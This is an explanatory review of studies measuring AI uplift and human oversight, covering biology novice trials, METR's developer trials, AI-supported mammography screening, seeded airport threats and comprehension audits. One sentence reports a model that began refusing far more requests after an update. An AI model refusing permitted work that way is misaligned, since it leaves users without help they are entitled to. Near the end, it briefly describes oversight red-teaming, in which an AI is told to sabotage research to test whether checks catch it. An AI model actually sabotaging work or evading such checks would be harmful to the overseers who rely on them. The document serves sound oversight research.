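*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

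*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a physical laboratory for Active Site, a non-profit. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks modelled on reconstructing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| | Computer-based study | Physical laboratory trial |
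|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 and 47 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, still a large gain. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

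AI did not help on one long design task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

Both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, so differences between models probably don't explain why only one found a clear effect. The reason may be that physical work needs skills that text can't easily teach. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Working scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT,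 which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

Hands-on skill is probably only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one task from the trial in November 2026. Participants had to plan on a computer before doing the physical work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and only 12 of them succeeded (21%), which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

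So some failures that looked like clumsiness may have started with bad advice from the AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. But these counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI planned better.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the rate without AI.

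Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

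The trial does rule out a very large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 of the trial's 77 participants with AI would have succeeded. Only four did, and a result that low would almost never occur by chance. The 17 virologists surveyed were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

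Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because people who get ahead on an early step tend to stay ahead on later ones. For each task, the researchers put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%.

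Small gains on single tasks can matter a lot when someone has to succeed at several. If three independent tasks each have a 40% chance of success, 6.4% of people will complete all three. If AI raises each chance to 50%, 12.5% will, nearly twice as many. A trial of this size would probably miss the difference. But someone who gets further with AI and still fails at the last step has not produced anything.

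Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate, before and after learning the result, the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The outbreak could be accidental or deliberate, and had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 respondents who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

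A small change seems about right. The trial is strong evidence that most novices fail at this work within eight weeks, with or without mid-2025 AI, but much weaker evidence on whether AI makes rare successes somewhat more common. That question matters more if many people might try.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programming offers a more direct comparison between artificial and real tasks. Earlier experiments had found that AI saves programmers a lot of time on artificial tasks, including 56% on building a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

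Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut the time by 20%.

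The developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, so having the option should not have slowed them down if they had known when it would help. Like the programmers who felt confident while missing defects, they misjudged their own performance. A company that surveyed them about the benefits of AI would have concluded that it sped them up, when it actually slowed them down.

This doesn't prove that artificial tasks always exaggerate the benefit of AI. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI probably had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. Studies of realistic work can also measure the benefit poorly. Becker and colleagues cite studies of ordinary programming work in which AI raised output by 14 to 51%, but those studies measured output by things like lines of code, and AI can write longer code without getting more done.

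### Why METR struggled to repeat its trial

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

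The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

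Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 60 of 100 equally long tasks and by 60% on the other 40. The average saving is 30%. If developers withhold half of those 40 tasks from the trial, it will show a saving of 22.5%. If they withhold all 40, it will show only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

That conclusion depends on developers having some idea which tasks AI speeds up. If their choices of which tasks to hold back were unrelated to the time AI actually saves, holding tasks back would not bias the result. The first trial gives reason to doubt their judgement, although people can be wrong about the average time saved and still be right about which tasks benefit most.

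The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have saved more time.

Once nearly everyone in a profession uses AI, people who are willing to work without it become unusual, so the results of a trial that relies on them apply less well to everyone else. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. That would avoid the need for an unaided group, but it would measure only what the newer model adds over the current one.

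### Errors that run in both directions

Like reader studies, uplift trials have small samples and artificial tasks. Zhang's trial had only ten novices, and asking each of them many questions doesn't make up for that. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and tested the tasks separately, whereas someone working alone would have to obtain everything and connect the steps. The trial therefore probably overstates what novices could achieve outside it. It is less clear whether the trial also overstates AI's contribution, because AI might help with the extra work too.

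Enriched prevalence has no close counterpart in uplift trials. In a reader study, researchers can add cancers to the test set, but in an uplift trial the rare event is a person succeeding, and researchers can't add successes. They can choose an easier task, but then many people will succeed without AI. In Active Site's trial, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of people without it. The researchers had expected fewer people to succeed without AI.

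People in the control group of an uplift trial may secretly use AI, a problem that reader studies seldom face. If AI adds 12 percentage points and a quarter of the control group uses it with the same benefit, the trial will show a gain of only nine points. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group reported using any. Zhang and colleagues could monitor only their own platform. They argue that most participants who did the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour regardless of their results. But pay that doesn't depend on results also gives people little reason to do well, so both groups may have scored below their best.

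A control group can also have too little help. Active Site didn't let participants post questions in online forums or message people outside the trial. A real novice could do both, and AI probably replaces some of the help that other people would give, so these restrictions may make AI look more useful than it is. A company deciding whether to release another model needs to know what it adds to the models people can already use, and a trial whose control group has no AI will usually overstate that.

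Many participants also don't use the AI models as well as they could. On one set of molecular biology questions in Zhang's study, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another set, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, though a few participants had found some of the questions posted online. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. People may get better at using AI, so a trial can understate how much the same model will help them later.

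In Active Site's trial, participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The estimate was too imprecise to rule out that skill or effort in using AI matters.

The models used in a trial are often out of date by the time it is published. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to a senior author writing for METR (2026). Participants got access to new models as the three participating companies released them, so they used a changing mix of models during the trial. Updates can also make a model less helpful. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update.

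A trial can understate or overstate the uplift that people would get outside it, and the senior author on Active Site's trial says nobody yet knows which is more common. A result of "no significant uplift" doesn't prove that a model is safe, because even a very large trial with a result close to zero would cover only one kind of person attempting one kind of task. As a researcher told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule it out on untested routes.

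### Should small studies aim for description instead?

Some researchers think that uplift studies should not try to reach statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Given two attempts at a three-day task, four of the five people with AI finished it, compared with three of the five without. A later test confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

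Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for human uplift trials because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use AI at each stage and what goes wrong. For example, an early version of their set-up used a model that could see and talk, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Counting successes and failures would not have revealed that problem. They also argue that these trials do not currently have to give regulators or designers a single yes-or-no answer.

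Describing what participants do can reveal things that success rates hide, but it doesn't show whether people who struggled with bad advice would have lost as much time without AI. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, because random assignment makes large groups similar on average. In the pilot, seven of the ten people finished. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of those seven in the AI group half the time. A study need not end in a yes or no, but a company eventually has to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

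Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that larger studies are better, other things being equal, and recommend one or more large experiments, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out where uplift happens. For an attacker who has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest about 100 people in the AI group to detect uplift that happens about 1% of the time. Even that is rather few, because if each person has a 1% chance of such a success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 300 people.

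The senior author who wrote for METR wants large trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for building a leading biology benchmark. The author thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. The plan assumes a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

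Large trials can still provide the detail that Romero-Severson and colleagues want. Active Site kept its participants' conversations with the models, and more than a year later Rodriguez and colleagues used those records, along with the notebooks, to trace some of the failures to bad advice.

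## Study designs that predict practice better

Testing an aid at work, on ordinary cases, is the surest way to learn whether it helps people there. Researchers rarely do this, mainly because ordinary cases contain few errors.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose people catch 70% of errors alone and 80% with an aid, and researchers compare two separate groups of cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

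(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290 errors

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much the two catch rates vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference between those rates. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, detecting a five-point gain would take about four times as many errors.

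| Share of cases with an error | Cases per group | Reviewing time at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 580 | 19 hours |
| 10% | 2,900 | 97 hours |
| 3% | about 9,700 | 322 hours |
| 0.5% | 58,000 | 1,933 hours |

At 0.5%, each group would take one person about a year of full-time work, and somebody would also have to establish the right answer for all 116,000 cases. Laboratories enrich their test sets to avoid this work.

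### Randomising inside a screening programme

National screening programmes handle enough cases that studies of them don't need enrichment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest.

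| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, about the reduction expected if nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than in the control group. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading narrowly met this standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that there were 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but a difference that small could easily be due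 to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading can safely replace most second readings, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

Roughly half of the rise in the catch rate comes from slower-growing cancers. The published figures imply that radiologists found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, so the control group probably had several dozen that nobody found within two years. If AI-supported reading had found only the 11 cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings, the catch rate would have risen to about 77%, which is about half the actual gain. Finding some of the slower-growing cancers early may save lives, but others would never have caused harm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the MASAI analyses did not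 measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were found. Each woman's results also cover only one round of screening, so part of the 29% rise in detections could be temporary, as Nishikawa described.

### Did reader studies predict this result?

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an earlier reader study of AI support for mammography. With AI, radiologists caught 86% of cancers, up from 83%, and their specificity rose from 77% to 79%. The study correctly suggested that radiologists could catch more cancers without raising more false alarms. But it compared the same readers with and without AI, while MASAI mostly compared one reader with AI against two without it, so MASAI's result could not have been calculated from the earlier figures.

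Other reader studies were too favourable to AI. In the studies that *ESR Essentials* summarises, AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 on ordinary digital mammograms, compared with 0.81 for human readers. When researchers instead compared AI with radiologists' original readings for consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well. This fits Gur's finding that radiologists do worse in the laboratory than in the clinic.

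Besides newer software, sorting the mammograms may have helped MASAI succeed where CAD failed, because those given two readers contained far more cancer than average. For example, if the riskiest tenth contained 80% of the cancers, prevalence in that tenth would be eight times the overall figure.

Results from other programmes suggest better software explains at least part of the improvement. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, AI acted as a separate reader, and the radiologists did not see its results before making their own judgements. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Both totals came from the same women, which removes much of the chance variation. However, this design cannot show whether radiologists would come to rely on the AI if they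 saw its results first.

Two larger results come from ordinary use. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so both have some of the weaknesses of the old CAD field studies. Still, the same bias is unlikely to have produced a gain in every programme.

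To separate the software's effect from the workflow's, MASAI would have needed a third group of about 53,000 women, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also notes that improvements depend on both the AI tool and how a programme uses it. Like Gilbert's CAD trial, MASAI doesn't show what a clinic with one reader per mammogram would gain.

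The aid still did not work in the randomised trial, but this result is easier to trust because random assignment rules out the possibility that one group had easier cancers, which nobody could rule out in Lehman's study. However, the trial randomised women, not radiologists, so other radiologists might benefit more or less from the aid. If the same radiologists read for both groups, using AI half the time might also have changed how well they read without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected in colonoscopy.

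A company that checks AI output could run the same kind of trial by randomly deciding which outputs its reviewers see with an aid. The main difficulty would be counting the errors that reviewers miss. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, but a wrong figure in a report may never be discovered. If 0.5% of outputs contain an error and reviewers miss a quarter of them, about one in 800 of the outputs they pass is wrong. Experts would have to check about 40,000 passed outputs to find 50 missed errors.

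### Seeded errors in live work

A cheaper way to measure misses is to add known errors to the work, as many airports do when screening bags. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the software had added a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag's image again with the threat removed; otherwise, staff search the bag.

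In the largest test of this method, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). The software added threats to 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1 to 4%. At that rate, a trial could collect 290 errors from 10,000 cases instead of 58,000 cases.

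Seeding can also show which individuals need help, if each person sees enough seeds. After about 100 seeded threats, roughly 70% of the variation between screeners' catch rates reflected real differences rather than chance. Reaching 80%, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend before a result has consequences for an individual, took an average of 214 seeded threats. Someone who reviews 50 AI outputs a day, 3% of them with seeded errors, would need about seven months to see 214 seeded errors.

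Buser and colleagues checked these scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on seeded threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger sample is useful evidence that scores on seeded threats reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items.

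Seeding threats does not give the true catch rate, however. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, but their catch rate on seeded threats was higher and rose over the years to around 90%. They may have improved or learned to recognise the images. The airport had about 250 threat objects for each of two types of X-ray machine and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. An average screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each object four or five times.

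Some seeded threats also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%).

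In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched the same images. Threats badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find. Without that flaw, the airport's miss rate on seeded threats would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so such flaws explain little of the gap between seeded threats and covert tests. Much of the gap may come from the difficulty of the covert tests, since the odds of passing the most complex ones were about an eighth of the odds for the simplest.

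The difficulty of seeds matters even more when an organisation uses them to estimate how many real errors it has missed. Suppose reviewers find 60 of 100 seeded bugs and 30 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the work contained about 50 natural bugs, and reviewers missed 20. If reviewers are only half as likely to find a natural bug, there were about 100, and they missed 70. Seeded threats at airports seem too easy, while the bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT were harder than natural ones, so an organisation can't assume that its estimate will be too low or too high. It could compare the difficulty of its seeds with that of natural errors that experts find in a random sample.

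Seeding also makes problems seem more common. Airports want this, because screeners who expect threats are less likely to miss them. But a catch rate measured with seeds in 3% of cases applies only while the seeding continues. Evans and colleagues limited this effect by adding so few cases that cancer prevalence rose only to about 1%. A lower seeding rate is more realistic but takes longer to produce enough errors. At 1%, an organisation would need about 29,000 cases to include 290 seeded errors.

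Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate the false alarm rate, because screeners also reject real bags for things like large bottles of liquid. Adding cases that experts know to be sound would make it possible to measure false alarms.

Even a good method needs reliable records. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found in 2016 that airports had not sent complete results from seeded threats to the national database in any year it examined. It blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. Good Morning America describes undercover tests, first reported in 2015, in which US airport security failed to stop inspectors carrying weapons or explosives 95% of the time. Those tests covered more than the X-ray image, so they don't contradict the European results, but they show that high scores on seeded images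 would not prove that a whole checkpoint works.

### Correcting laboratory results for conditions at work

Researchers can also run a study in the laboratory and adjust its results to predict practice. The simplest adjustment is to sort the errors in the test cases by type and measure the catch rate for each type, which is the share of those errors that participants catch. If *c*ₖ is the catch rate for type *k* and *w*ₖ is that type's share of all errors in practice, the predicted catch rate in practice is the sum of *w*ₖ*c*ₖ over all types.

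The share of cancers that an aid misses in a test can reverse the test's result. An aid like the one that Taib and colleagues tested could lower the overall catch rate in a test where it misses many cancers, yet raise it in practice if it misses few.

Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025) used this kind of correction to describe the airport's images. Screeners had missed 12% of the seeded threats at work, but the researchers deliberately took 25% of their test images from those misses. The correction in effect gives each missed image about half its original weight and each caught image slightly more. The researchers could make it because they knew exactly how the two sets differed. A company that has just bought a new AI system can't yet make this correction, because it doesn't know what mistakes the system will make.

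Researchers have to assume that they know each type's share at work, that the test includes every important type, and that people catch each type as often at work as in the test. The last assumption is often wrong. For example, the court in Los Angeles approved defective cases of a kind that law students mostly rejected, and no reweighting of the students' results would have predicted that.

The prevalence of errors is one difference between the laboratory and practice that researchers can study directly, by running the test at several prevalence levels and extending the trend. The table uses invented results, which assume that people's ability to tell errors from sound cases stays constant (*d′* = 1.8) while their criterion rises by 0.15 for each unit of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the prevalence.

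| Prevalence | Cases needed for 50 errors | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, tested | 100 | 88% | 27% |
| 10%, tested | 500 | 81% | 18% |
| 2%, tested | 2,500 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.5%, predicted | 10,000 | 66% | 8% |

The three tests take 3,100 cases together, less than a third of what a direct test at 0.5% would take. The prediction depends on the trend continuing below 2%, where there is little laboratory evidence. Researchers would also need to repeat the test at every level with the aid, because Kunar and colleagues found that an aid's effect can change with prevalence. Participants need to see enough cases at each level, or be told the true prevalence, to form realistic expectations.

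Measuring changes over time requires repeated sessions with the same people. Researchers could randomly assign some people to use the aid for several weeks and others to work without it, then test everyone with and without the aid. This would show whether the benefit shrinks as people get better at the task, and whether those who used the aid have become worse at working without it. A study lasting a few weeks can't show what happens after a year, but it would be long enough to show the kind of change Jain and colleagues saw between rounds, without the uncertainty about who had dropped out.

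### Collecting evidence in stages

No single study design is sufficient, so an organisation could start with a laboratory study, move to a small workplace trial, and keep measuring after it adopts the aid. Each later stage would test a prediction from the one before.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes part of such a sequence for AI agents. The organisation uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which outputs a person must review, then tests the rule on new cases without changing it. This avoids a weakness in the Gemini experiment, where researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

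In an example using 750 questions about patients' records, two AI systems were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's answers but only 29.6% of the second's, evidently because the second system's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. However, the method can estimate these figures by replaying saved answers without a reviewer. It then requires an assumption about how well people handle the answers they receive, which is the hardest part to know in advance.

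An organisation can introduce the aid at randomly chosen sites first, as in the US veterans' study of colonoscopy, and use the later sites as a comparison at little extra cost. Monitoring has to continue after that because a system can be in use without working well. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. In an independent test, its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

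### What guidelines and reporting standards require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials of how AI access affects people. It recommends that researchers register their plan before collecting data, choose one main outcome, track who actually used AI, and report effect sizes with confidence intervals. It also recommends that they check both groups for harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill, and state which people, tasks and settings their results apply to.

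For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. In the example of 70% and 80% catch rates, this raises the requirement from 290 errors per group to about 490, or 98,500 cases at 0.5% prevalence. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. An 80% chance of detecting such an effect requires about 170 to 300 people per group. The typical uplift trial that Paskov and colleagues examined was much smaller.

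These demands would make false positives rarer, but a trial could meet them and still predict practice badly. None of the 33 guidelines specifies how common errors should be in a test of oversight. The guidelines are also voluntary, and their developers acknowledge nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower and covers only how well AI companies report their tests of models on chemical and biological questions. Reports should include the exact model version, the grading method, the uncertainty in the scores and how well people did on the same test. Companies should also state what result would have changed their conclusion and how long they had to interpret the results before release. A poor test can still meet the standard if it is reported well. For human uplift studies, the standard has only preliminary guidance, in an appendix.

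### Comprehension audits

An organisation could also check whether its staff understand the AI-written work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes this for frontier AI companies, where AI now writes most new code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible would have little time to prepare before explaining it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Each important part would need at least one person who understands it.

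If the team failed an audit, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems. Auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces of work would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all work would fail, but the same chance would require 90 audits if only 5% would.

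Auditors would need long-term access to staff and internal systems. Some of that access now exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Testing whether employees understand their own work would go beyond these assessments.

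The proposal's main weakness is that people who understand a system may still miss errors. A programmer who can explain a system very well might still approve a dangerous command when busy, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people check more carefully, which is plausible but untested. A company could test this by seeding errors and comparing how many are caught by teams that pass the audit and teams that fail it.

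The paper also discusses proposals by Chan and colleagues that would measure oversight more directly. In "oversight red-teaming", a company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. In a retrospective, the company studies defects that got through and how much review they had received.

### Do AI companies use scalable oversight in practice?

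Bodkin and colleagues write that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using scalable-oversight protocols in production. As of early December 2026, this still seems to be true of debate and similar methods. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats scalable oversight as a research area. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's main protections. Some companies may use debate without disclosing it.

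The statement would be wrong if it covered every use of AI to supervise AI. Claude Code's automated check already blocks commands from a coding agent, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions many examples of AI helping with monitoring and human verification. But an automated check that replaces a person's judgement differs from a method that helps the person judge.

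If no company has adopted debate yet, the first one to do so could still randomise its use from the start, which US clinics never did with computer-aided detection (CAD). For example, when people compare answers for training, a randomly chosen half of the comparisons could include a debate, and experts could check a sample from each half.
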